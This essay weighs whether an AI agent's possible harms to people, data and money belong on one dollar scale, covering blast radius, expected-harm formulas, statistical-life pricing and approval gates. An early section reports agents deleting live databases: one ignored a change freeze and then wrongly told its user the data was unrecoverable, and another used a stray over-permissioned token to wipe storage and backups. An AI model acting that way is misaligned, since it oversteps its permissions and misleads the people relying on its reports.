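# Putting harm to people, harm to data and financial loss on one money scale for AI agent actions

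## What is being measured, and why one scale is wanted

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can run database commands, send messages, move money or change the settings of other machines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly defines such systems as ones that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. An agent's mistakes take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's do harm only if somebody acts on them.

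Some developers add a safeguard that estimates how much damage an AI agent's proposed action could do, then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. The damage might be death or injury, exposure of personal records, or loss of money, and these have no natural unit in common. People disagree about whether to convert all of it into dollars so that one limit can cover everything.

### Why the estimate comes before the action

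In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) collect three cases in which an agent deleted a company's live database. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted one during a declared freeze on changes, then wrongly told the user that the data was unrecoverable. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club used an out-of-date record of existing infrastructure when it ran a teardown command, which destroyed the database and its automatic snapshots. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS ran into a login problem, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. All three companies recovered their data because there was another copy or an undo mechanism that the agent could not reach.

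Even low-stakes actions cannot always be reversed. On 11 August 2026, ASD (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not undo the change. The harm fell on a stranger to the user and involved neither financial loss nor leaked data.

Sending every action to a human would catch such cases in principle, but people who face constant prompts begin to click "approve" by reflex, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. It proposes a gate with two sets of rules, one that blocks dangerous actions unconditionally and one that allows low-risk actions, so that a person reviews only the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires the agent to hand over to a human if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if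 the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Both designs need a measure of potential damage before the action runs.

An agent's own caution may not be enough to keep its actions safe. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on short scenarios, changing one feature of the situation at a time. Removing the human check before execution turned 52.3% of the cases that the models had previously handled safely into unsafe ones.

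### Blast radius and its units

The safeguard estimates what is usually called the blast radius, which is how far the damage from an action could reach if it goes wrong, counting the people, records, systems and money exposed. Cloud engineers used the term before AI agents arrived. The blog post *Blast Radius (2021)* gives an example from Amazon's cloud business, whose backup power supplies had grown so large that they filled dedicated rooms. Amazon put a small unit in each rack instead, so that the failure of one would affect less equipment.

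Recent papers on agents agree on the general idea but count quite different things. Kaya and colleagues count protected database rows (roughly, records) that the database's own undo features cannot recover. Even this apparently simple unit requires a judgement about what matters. With the databases in their default configuration, 392 trials ended in a loss, but in 215 of those the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Whether to count those 215 depends on how much one values a spare copy.

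Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measure service traffic. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs faults in web applications made of many small connected services. It first tries each proposed repair in a simulated copy of the application, then computes

blast radius = Σ (traffic weight of a service × chance that the repair degrades it),

summing over every service within three links of the target. The weight is the service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The "chance" is the share of a simulated minute during which the service becomes markedly slower or produces more errors. A service with weight 0.8 that suffers for half the minute therefore adds 0.4.

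GuardedAct then combines this reach with a score for how easily staff could undo that type of action, so it can let actions with very wide reach through. Under the published formula and default threshold, a configuration rollback runs automatically even if it has the largest blast radius of any candidate, because it is easy to reverse, while a restart with half that reach goes to a human. In 500 trials on one benchmark application, unchecked repairs by a language model degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services, against 5.2% under GuardedAct, which sent 35% of actions to people. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but raised the human review rate from 5% to 80% and lowered successful recoveries from 94% to 65%.

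Rows and traffic have little to do with injury. Shang and colleagues use a more relevant measure of scale, the number of distinct entities an action touches, such as one recipient or all employees. They keep it separate from how intense the harm is, how vulnerable its target is and whether anyone can reverse it. In their example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the computer is running either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor. Scale alone cannot distinguish these cases because each affects one machine, even though shutting down the monitor could do far more harm.

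*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses scores without units, but those scores still imply an exchange rate between harms, meaning an amount of one harm treated as equal to a unit of another. Each resource gets a blast-radius score between 0 and 1 when the system goes live, and each agent gets a ceiling. Every action uses up part of that allowance, and the agent can reach only those resources whose score fits within what remains. If a payroll table scores 0.2 and a mail server 0.4, whoever set the scores has treated two payroll tables as equal to one mail server.

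A single scale is attractive because a gate must return one verdict per action, a budget needs a common quantity to subtract from, and an operator choosing between two plans has to rank them. If different harms have to be traded off anyway, dollars at least make the exchange rates visible, and insurers already work in dollars. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates agents' losses in dollars, then calculates what an insurer would owe after the deductible, the policy limit and a discount for doubt about who caused the loss. Its amounts draw on 31 public events, none of them an insurance claim over an AI agent, so they are a check on the rough size of losses but no guide to their frequency. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) builds the price into the gate. Each action with side effects carries a charge against a reserve and runs only if the reserve can cover it.

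### The expected-harm identity

Reach alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent that can touch a million records but almost never errs may be safer than a clumsy one with access to a thousand. Banks face a similar problem with loans, and they estimate the average loss as the chance of default, times the share of the debt they fail to recover, times the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, who work at the US Federal Reserve and write in a personal capacity, carry that formula over to agents:

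expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius.

The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step carries a chance h of a harmful action, then over T steps the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.4% and 12 steps that comes to about 4.7%, and with 24 steps to about 9.2%. (The authors describe this growth as faster than proportional. Their formula actually gives slightly less than a doubling.)

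Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody recovers. Recovery requires noticing the damage in time and being able to repair it. If staff notice 90% of errors in time and can repair 80% of those they notice, they recover 72% of the damage, and 28% remains.

Blast radius, the last factor, is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. Nagaraj and Lee want it measured under stress, because an attacker may activate permissions that an agent holds but doesn't normally use. The identity covers one kind of harm at a time. Nagaraj and Lee keep financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches as separate quantities, and deny that there is a defensible exchange rate between them.

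Multiplying the three factors' averages gives the average harm if the factors vary independently, but underestimates it if they rise together. Suppose, in relative units, that all three factors equal 1 on a quiet day and 3 on a bad day, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. Each factor averages 2, so the product of the averages is 8. But the harm is 1 on quiet days and 27 on bad days, so the average harm is 14.

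An attack on an agent produces this pattern because it makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who might reverse them, and exposes more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulate 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, of which 3% come under attack. During an attack, the chance of a financially harmful action rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, the unrecovered share of the damage rises from 15% to 75%, and the reach grows by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true average in the simulation is $1,775, 2.1 times as much. Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration and calibrated none of them to a real deployment, so the simulation shows the direction of the error but not its size in any actual system.

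### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It is the right quantity for budgeting over many similar actions, but it can be small even when a disastrous loss is possible. In the same simulation, one session in a hundred loses more than $16,764, and one in a thousand loses more than $373,084, which is 210 times the average.

Those two figures are quantiles, which are levels that losses exceed with a stated frequency. Worst-case loss is instead the loss if everything within the action's reach goes wrong. For an agent with access to 50,000 patient records, it is 50,000 exposed records, whether the odds of that are one in a hundred or one in a billion. Worst-case loss needs no estimate of probability, which is an advantage when agents are new and nobody has good failure rates. However, it is the same for a reckless action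 and a careful one with the same reach.

Even for financial harm, which needs no exchange rate, the choice of statistic can change whether an agent meets a limit. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 on financial harm and simulate progressively stronger human review and better means of reversal. With enough of both, the loss that only one session in a hundred exceeds falls below the limit, but the average loss across the worst one per cent of sessions always stays above it. Those sessions include rare, irreversible transfers, typically around $80,000, which review makes less frequent but not smaller. A claim that an agent stays under a dollar limit therefore means little unless it specifies the statistic.

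### Three positions and one hospital

The first position is to use a single money scale, converting every harm into dollars, adding them up and capping the total. The second is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm and require an action to meet all of them. The third is to start with hard limits that no benefit or saving elsewhere can justify breaking, and to put a dollar value only on what remains.

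A hypothetical case lets us compare harm to people, harm to data and financial loss. A hospital's AI agent must move a patient database to a new system. It can move the data at once (Plan A), pause the clinical system during the move (Plan B), or use an outside vendor (Plan C).

| Plan | Money | Patient records | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: move at once | 10% chance of $200,000 in downtime | 1% chance of exposing 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 chance of one death |
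| B: pause the clinical system | certain cost of $300,000 | no exposure | 1 in 10,000 chance of one death |
| C: use an outside vendor | certain cost of $20,000 | 2% chance of exposing 50,000 | no risk |

The worst-case loss includes a death under both Plan A and Plan B, even though a death is ten times more likely under Plan B. Expected loss, calculated separately in each unit, accounts for that difference. It is $20,000, 500 exposed records and 0.00001 deaths for Plan A; $300,000, no exposed records and 0.0001 deaths for Plan B; and $20,000, 1,000 exposed records and no deaths for Plan C. No plan has the lowest expected loss in all three units. Plans A and C have the same expected financial loss, so a hospital that considers only expected losses and chooses A over C is accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone to spare, on average, 500 patients the exposure of their records.

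## The case for a single money scale

Regulatory economists put harms on a money scale to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. Cyber-risk modellers do it to tell a company's board how much a breach might cost, and some firms now apply the same method to AI agents. All of them would assess the hospital's three plans by multiplying the probability of each harm by its value in money and adding the results.

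### The scale as a formula

An analyst lists the ways an action could turn out. For each outcome, the analyst multiplies the quantity of each harm by its price, adds the results, and weights the total by the outcome's probability:

expected harm in dollars = Σ P(outcome) × [deaths × price per death + records exposed × price per record + dollars lost],

summed over all the outcomes. Injuries or any other harm would add further terms. The usual price for a death is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The safeguard then allows the action if the total falls below the cap.

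Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a death costs $10 million and an exposed record $100. The hospital's plans then compare as follows.

| Plan | Money | Records | Life | Expected total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move at once | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100 | $70,100 | $15.2 million |
| B: pause the clinical system | $300,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $301,000 | $10.3 million |
| C: use an outside vendor | $20,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $5.02 million |

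Plan A has the lowest expected total, and the prices don't have to be exact for this to hold. With a death priced at $10 million, Plan A stays cheapest at any price per record between $0.20 and about $560. In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) compared the costs and benefits of 57 lifesaving programmes and found that, within a broad range, the value they assigned to averting a death usually made no difference to the policy conclusion. A rough price can therefore be good enough, unless it is close to the point where a different option becomes cheapest.

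The ranking of the plans still depends on the choice of statistic. At the same prices, Plan A is the best of the three on expected loss and the worst on worst-case loss. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to quantity, so it treats exposing 50,000 records as 50,000 times as bad as exposing one.

### Every choice already implies a price

Suppose the hospital could spend $500 on a check that lowers the chance of a patient's death by 1 in 10,000. If it buys the check, it is acting as though averting a death is worth at least $5 million ($500 ÷ 0.0001), and if it declines, at most $5 million. It can't buy every check, so over time its choices will set upper and lower limits on the dollar value it places on averting a death, even if nobody at the hospital has written that value down.

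Choosing between plans also implies an exchange rate between different harms. If plans are compared by expected loss, preferring Plan A to Plan C makes sense only if one death counts for less than 50 million exposed records. A hospital that refuses to state an exchange rate still applies one through its choices, but nobody can check it.

Critics can challenge the assumptions behind an explicit price. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026) argues that if an agent's risk figure rests on an asset value, an assumed time to detect errors and a judgement about which actions are reversible, a reviewer who is not an engineer can dispute any of the three, whereas a proprietary score out of ten gives them nothing to dispute. Kovrr sells risk quantification and has an interest in this conclusion, but the point applies to anyone's figures.

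In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), John Graham, who oversaw the White House review of federal regulations in the early 2000s, responds to the many people who find it offensive to put a price on life. He points out that safety rules slightly reduce the chance of death for large numbers of unidentified people, rather than rescuing identifiable ones such as a trapped miner. He thinks analysts can weigh such reductions against cost without acting immorally. The risk in Plan A is of the same kind, since nobody knows which patient would die. Graham also denies that pricing always weakens protection, and describes how his office used it to advance rules on diesel exhaust and coal plant emissions.

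The argument is weak where it infers a price from a choice. The hospital may have declined the $500 check because it doubted the 1 in 10,000 estimate, or because a regulation required it to spend the money elsewhere. The implied price is calculated as if the estimates were right and nothing else mattered. It doesn't show that the hospital values the harm at that price, or that it should use the same price next time.

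### Unequal prices waste lives

However, a separate reason to apply the same price each time is that doing so can avert more deaths for the same money. Suppose a government spends $50 million on a measure that averts one death and refuses another that would avert a death for $1 million. Swapping the first for the second would avert the same number of deaths and save $49 million. If the government could repeat the cheaper measure 50 times, the original $50 million would avert 50 deaths, 49 more than before.

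This calculation shows, without putting a value on a life, that whenever two measures differ in their cost per death averted, shifting money to the cheaper one saves more people. This holds until the last dollar spent on each measure buys the same amount of safety. The calculation assumes that the cheaper measure can be expanded and that the money can be moved. The second assumption often fails, because private firms usually bear the cost of a safety rule, and repealing the rule does not transfer their savings to a vaccination programme.

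Trades between different harms can be wasteful in the same way. Suppose a hospital lets its pharmacy agent run a one-in-a-million risk of a death to keep 10 patients' records from being exposed, but forbids its radiology agent to run the same risk to protect the records of 1,000 patients. Reversing the two rulings would leave the risk of death unchanged and expose the records of 990 fewer patients. A consistent exchange rate between harms rules out this kind of mistake. The rate could use another unit, but dollars are the obvious choice when financial loss is one of the harms.

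### The Tengs studies

*A Review of the Record* (Morrall, 1986) was an early attempt to compare the benefits and costs of 44 US health and safety rules. The best-known evidence on the losses from inconsistent prices comes from a larger project at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, which Graham directed in the 1990s.

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 measures against premature death in the United States. Where they could, they converted the estimates to net cost per year of life saved. (A measure that lets someone who would have died at 45 live to 80 saves 35 life-years.) Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million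 for controlling toxins.

Agencies may be rejecting the expensive measures, so a wide spread in cost per life-year doesn't by itself show waste. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and Graham therefore examined which measures the country was paying for. For the 185 measures with national data on cost and effect, they asked experts what share of the target population received each one. They then compared actual spending with a hypothetical portfolio that funded the cheapest life-years first.

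Tengs summarised the results in a 1997 report for a think tank, the National Center for Policy Analysis. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 life-years if the country had funded every measure costing less than about $600,000 per life-year and no others. The 1996 study estimated the difference at about 60,200 lives a year.

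Tengs and Graham found no relation between the cost-effectiveness of 139 government regulations and whether they were adopted. These regulations cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years out of a possible 211,000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted a rule on benzene in waste operations at $19 million per life-year, while the workplace safety agency had not adopted a standard for electric power work at $59,000 per life-year.

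The NCPA report also compares cost-effectiveness with simpler rules for choosing among ten of the measures on a fixed budget of $210 million. Existing spending on the ten saved 7,645 life-years. Funding the measures that affect the most people would save 8,999, and funding the most effective measures first would save 8,357. Funding the cheapest life-years first would save 9,325, only about a fifth more than existing spending in this small example.

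### Heinzerling's criticism and the reply

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, criticized both the studies and Graham's use of them. Her most damaging objection is that the study may have counted money nobody was spending. Ninety of the 185 measures were toxin controls within the EPA's remit, and 79 of those never took effect. Yet Tengs had told the Senate that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 controls that no agency required as at least partly in place. If firms weren't paying for those controls, there was no money to move from them, and the estimate of 60,200 lives saved is too high.

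Tengs answered that firms might have adopted some of these controls anyway, according to the experts her team consulted. Heinzerling, in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), found this implausible for measures costing millions of dollars per life saved. She also noted that neither author had disclosed which controls they counted or to what extent, although she had asked. Heinzerling's argument is stronger. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how much of the total would remain after a correction.

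Heinzerling also found duplicates in the list of 185 measures. It includes arsenic controls at glass plants twice and radionuclide controls at phosphorus plants five times, because different analysts had studied the same measure. Their estimates for the glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. If the reallocation saved money by choosing the lower of two estimates for the same measure, that saving was also an illusion, but she could not tell from the published study whether this happened.

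A further objection is that the studies counted only years of life. Controlling toxins also prevents non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, but the studies left those benefits out. Tengs replied that other kinds of measures also have uncounted benefits. Heinzerling agreed, but thought the omission understates the benefits of environmental rules most, since a helmet law does nothing for ecosystems.

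A defender of the money scale can treat this objection as an argument for the scale, because Tengs and Graham divided dollars by life-years to avoid pricing the other benefits, and a full money scale would include them. But it would include only the benefits that somebody has priced. If an agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list, the scale would omit that harm unless somebody had added a term for lost places.

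Heinzerling also objected to discounting, which means valuing future benefits less than present ones. Tengs and Graham discounted future life-years by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted for about an eighth of a year. This greatly lowers the measured value of preventing cancers that take decades to develop. Tengs defended discounting with the Keeler–Cretin paradox, in which money earns interest and future lives count in full, so it always looks better to invest now and save more people later, and nobody is ever saved. Heinzerling replied that lifesaving may become more expensive in the meantime, and that pollution released today can't be prevented decades from now. The dispute matters less for most agent actions, because their harms tend to arrive quickly.

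Finally, she objected to what Graham had told Congress. He had called the lives lost "statistical murder" and cited the findings as grounds for reforming regulation. But more than half of the potential gain lay in medicine, and less than 2% could come from moving resources within the EPA. Tengs told the Senate that the studies had not analysed the output of the regulatory system. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), she described their finding more narrowly, saying that moving resources to more cost-effective measures could save more lives for the same money.

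The figure of 60,200 is therefore too uncertain to use as a measure of the harm from inconsistent prices. The logic of reallocation doesn't depend on it, and neither does the wide spread in estimated cost per life-year. But that spread includes a detail that complicates the efficiency argument, since nine of the ten most expensive measures among the 587 were toxin controls that no agency ever implemented. Regulators avoided many of the least cost-effective measures even without a single enforced price.

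### One account for every action and agent

A single money scale also simplifies bookkeeping. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a company may run hundreds of agents. Expected losses in dollars can be added across all these actions, even when the losses are correlated. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day with an expected loss of five cents each, it uses $50 of a daily budget, and 20 such agents use $1,000. Deaths and records can each be totaled separately, but only a common unit gives the operator one budget to track and an insurer one amount to cover.

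Cyber-risk modellers already keep accounts of this kind, often using a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and breaks each part down further. Consider a hospital agent that handles patient data, with invented numbers:

1. The agent prepares 400 exports of patient data a year and addresses 1% of them wrongly, which makes 4 threat events.
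2. The hospital's filters miss 5% of those, which makes 0.2 loss events a year, or one every five years.
3. Each loss event costs $150,000 directly, for investigation and repair.
4. In 60% of loss events, patients or regulators react, at an average further cost of $1 million. That adds $600,000 to the average event.

The expected loss is 0.2 × $750,000 = $150,000 a year. Analysts using FAIR can also report a range or a probability, such as a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next 12 months. The FAIR Institute allows non-financial measures, such as the probability that a mission fails, but most users work in dollars.

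Kovrr wants agent risk expressed in money so that a board can compare it with cyber, operational and credit risk when they compete for the same budget. It also suggests how to estimate the quantities in the formula. For example, if an agent exposes 20 records a minute and staff take 30 minutes to notice, the action exposes 600 records. The calculation has to include whatever the agent can reach through other agents it can call.

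The bookkeeping argument has two difficulties. The first is that simple addition works only for average losses. Suppose each of two independent agents has a 0.8% chance per year of losing $1 million. Their expected losses are $8,000 each and $16,000 together. Each agent alone meets a rule allowing a loss in at most one year in a hundred, but the pair breaks it, because the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.6%. An operator who cares about rare disasters therefore can't approve agents one at a time and add up the results.

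The other difficulty is deciding whose losses to count. FAIR sorts losses into six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and lost competitive advantage. All six fall on the organisation. If Plan A killed a patient, the hospital's FAIR analysis would include a lawsuit and some bad publicity, whereas a regulatory economist would enter the value of a statistical life. The two dollar figures could differ by millions. An insurer can use the hospital's figure, but it leaves out any harm to patients that doesn't cost the hospital money.

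Everyone who prices agent risk has trouble estimating the probabilities. Kovrr concedes that most failures specific to agents have no known base rate. Analysts can borrow a rate for stolen credentials from ordinary security incidents, but for attacks that redirect an agent's goals they have only a handful of demonstrations and disclosed incidents. Kovrr recommends running the calculation at plausible extremes and reporting the range. If the chance of exposing 50,000 records is between 0.1% and 5%, then at $100 per record the expected loss is between $5,000 and $250,000. An operator with a $100,000 cap can't tell from that range whether to let the agent proceed.

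## Pricing deaths and injuries

The $10 million per death in the hospital table was a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. An operator who wants a defensible price will probably borrow one from a government. The US Department of Transportation adjusts the figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) each year, and the current figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts a workplace death at £2,264,000 in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. Economists worked out these figures for roads and workplaces, so it isn't obvious that they suit the actions of an AI agent.

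### What the price measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. The VSL is then $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing whose. The figure is not a price that anyone has put on their own certain death.

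Analysts assume that the amount people would pay to remove a risk rises in proportion to its size. In the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), for example, a person who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000. The department expects this assumption to fail once the payment is a substantial part of a year's income. At $14.2 million per death, it implies that a person would pay $142,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which most people could not afford.

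Earlier analysts valued a death by the earnings it cut off, which makes a retired person's death worth nothing if only pay is counted. *The value of life revisited* (Abelson, 2024) reports that Australia used this approach until the early 2000s. In 2000 its transport economists priced a road death at about A$1.36 million, including A$540,000 for lost paid work, A$500,000 for lost work at home and in the community, and A$319,000 for lost quality of life.

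### Estimates from wages and surveys

Nobody sells small reductions in the risk of death by themselves, so economists have to infer the price, for example from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it accept a price of $10 million per death. Real jobs differ in many ways, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the effect of danger on pay from everything else.

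Wage studies never fully separate pay for danger from pay for other features of a job. If dangerous jobs are also dirty or noisy and the data don't record it, some of the pay for dirt and noise gets counted as pay for danger, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate is too low if workers underestimate the danger and so accept too little extra pay for it. People who especially fear injury tend to avoid dangerous jobs, so the workers in the sample may accept less pay for the same risk than the public would.

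The US figure comes from wage studies. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation reviewed 15 that used the national census of fatal work injuries and averaged the estimates from nine of them. Those estimates ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, and their average was $9.14 million. The department left out the other six, including two with estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which it judged implausibly high. Keeping those two would have raised the average to $12.7 million. The economist behind one of them conceded that his estimates were very high, but excluding a study because of its result lets the analyst's expectations influence the average.

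Since then the department has updated the price with a formula:

new VSL = old VSL × (growth factor of prices) × (growth factor of real incomes)^ε,

where ε, the income elasticity, is the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. The department sets ε at 1. Between 2012 and 2015 prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%, which took the value from $9.1 million to $9.6 million. The same procedure has since brought it to $14.2 million. The increase of 56% since 2012 therefore contains no new evidence about how people trade money against risk.

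The other way is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. A survey can describe the risk precisely and can cover risks that have no market price. But the answers are hypothetical, and they often don't rise in proportion to the risk. If respondents would pay $200 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and only $250 to remove one twice as large, the VSL is $2 million or $1.25 million, depending on which question the researcher asked.

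Two Australian road surveys produced very different values for preventing a death. The first, with 213 respondents, produced a value of about A$6.4 million in 2007 prices. It gave people the number of deaths on each route but not the chance of dying on a trip, so they had to guess how many others used the road. A later survey of 3,844 people produced A$1.86 million, which Abelson calls extraordinarily low and does not try to explain. The UK figure rests on a 1999 study that fails numerous tests of validity, according to *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality" (VPF)*. British analysts of road injuries have nonetheless kept the same willingness-to-pay method since 1997, according to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*.

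### Official values for deaths and injuries

At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, HSE's price for a death is about $2.9 million, a fifth of the American one. Abelson gives two main reasons why US values are higher than European and Australian ones. Americans have higher incomes, and US agencies rely on wage studies, which mostly measure what people demand for accepting a risk. European agencies rely more on surveys about what people would pay to reduce a risk, which usually produce lower figures.

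HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per workplace death consists of £1,694,000 for the human cost and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output and medical care. HSE estimates that the employer bears £111,200 of the total, or about a twentieth. A company that prices an agent's actions only by its own losses, as users of FAIR do, could therefore understate the harm of a death by a factor of 20.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, but the US Department of Transportation found no willingness-to-pay estimates that covered the whole range of severity. It therefore estimates the share of a person's remaining healthy life that each class of injury takes away, and prices the injury at that share of the VSL. Multiplying the department's 2016 fractions by the current VSL gives these prices.

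| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 |

Analysts count only the worst injury each person suffers. On this scale, 333 minor injuries cost about as much as one death. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one serious injury has an expected cost of $1,491, slightly more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death. A safeguard that checks only for possible deaths could therefore miss most of the harm to people.

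Whether the price should depend on the victim's age has been a political dispute. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced new guidance in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life*, which valued the lives of people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. Commissioner Trumka, who wanted stronger rules to protect children, welcomed the guidance in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*.

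The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, half of them outside the United States, and that they asked about deaths from illness, whereas the commission regulates dangerous products. It also found it arbitrary to halve the value of a small risk to someone's life when they turn 18. Its remaining reasons were that other agencies use one value, that courts might strike down rules based on the higher value, and that doubling the value for children could look like a way to inflate the benefits of regulation.

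The evidence for exactly doubling the value was thin, and one of the researchers behind it had called the ratio uncertain. But weak evidence for a difference doesn't show that the values are equal, and a single price for all ages is also a policy choice. The notice says the doubled value was specified for sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning a calculation under a different assumption, so the practical effect may have been smaller than the dispute suggests. CPSC (2026) presented the withdrawal as the reversal of a Biden-era policy. Official prices can change with the government, and in 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop pricing some health benefits. An operator who copies an official figure into a safeguard should record which version it used, or a later update could change what the agent may do even though the danger is the same.

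### The hospital's plans at official prices

The chance of a death under Plan A is priced at 0.00001 × $14.2 million = $142. The chance under Plan B is ten times higher, so it is priced at $1,420. At the British price, the risks come to about £23 and £226.

These amounts are small beside the $20,000 of expected downtime under Plan A or the $300,000 cost of Plan B, so uncertainty about the VSL hardly matters. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation told analysts to test their results with values from $5.4 million to $13.4 million, around a central figure of $9.6 million. Applying the same proportions today would give a range of about $8 million to $20 million, which values the risk in Plan A at between $80 and $198.

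The price matters much more where deaths are likely. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives a training example of a $50 million project to replace a railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years. At $13.7 million per death, the value for base year 2024, avoiding 0.7 deaths a year is worth $9.59 million, and the time drivers would save is worth $403,155. Discounted at 7% a year over ten years of use, the benefits come to about 1.4 times the cost. The project stops paying for itself if a death is priced below about $9.6 million, so it would fail at the British price. An agent that schedules ambulances or controls a chemical plant may face choices more like the crossing example than the database one.

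The VSL is a weaker basis for a cap on worst-case loss. The worst-case column in the hospital table included the full price of a death, as though it had happened, but the VSL comes from what people pay beforehand to make a death slightly less likely. Abelson, citing the economist Colmer, notes that it does not measure the loss of an individual life after the fact. An operator can still enter $14.2 million in that column as a convention, but no wage study or survey has measured the loss from a death that has already happened.

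### Whether the price transfers to an agent's victims

Safety agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) for small risks to people they can't identify, but it fails when the victim is known. Abelson imagines a sailor drowning off Western Australia whose rescue would cost A$5.6 million, slightly more than Australia's official VSL of A$5.4 million. It would be odd to let him drown because of that difference. The VSL is based on what people pay to reduce small risks, but the sailor already faces a large one, and we can learn little about what rescuers owe him from what other people pay for safer roads.

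An agent can move from one kind of case to the other during a task. Plan B begins as a remote risk spread over everyone in the hospital. Suppose the agent then discovers a patient whose drug doses currently depend on the clinical system, and who would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the system paused. The formula prices this risk at 0.1 × $14.2 million = $1.42 million. It gives the same price to a 1 in 10,000 risk to each of 1,000 patients, which also comes to 0.1 expected deaths. Only the risk spread over 1,000 patients resembles the choices from which economists derived the VSL.

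Economists can fairly reply that they never meant the value of a statistical life (VSL) to apply to drowning sailors, and that most of what agents do creates small risks to anonymous people. But because the VSL is meant only for risks of that kind, a safeguard can't rely on the dollar total alone. It has to track each person's risk as well as the expected number of deaths, and apply a different rule when one person's risk becomes large.

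Another problem is that the VSL rises with income. In the studies that the US Department of Transportation reviewed, estimates of its income elasticity range from about 0.5 to 1.6 for workers as a whole, and one study found 2.24 at low incomes. If the elasticity is 1, people with half the income have half the VSL. An agent using individual values to decide which of two clinics to take offline would then choose the one with poorer patients, even if the risk of death were somewhat higher there.

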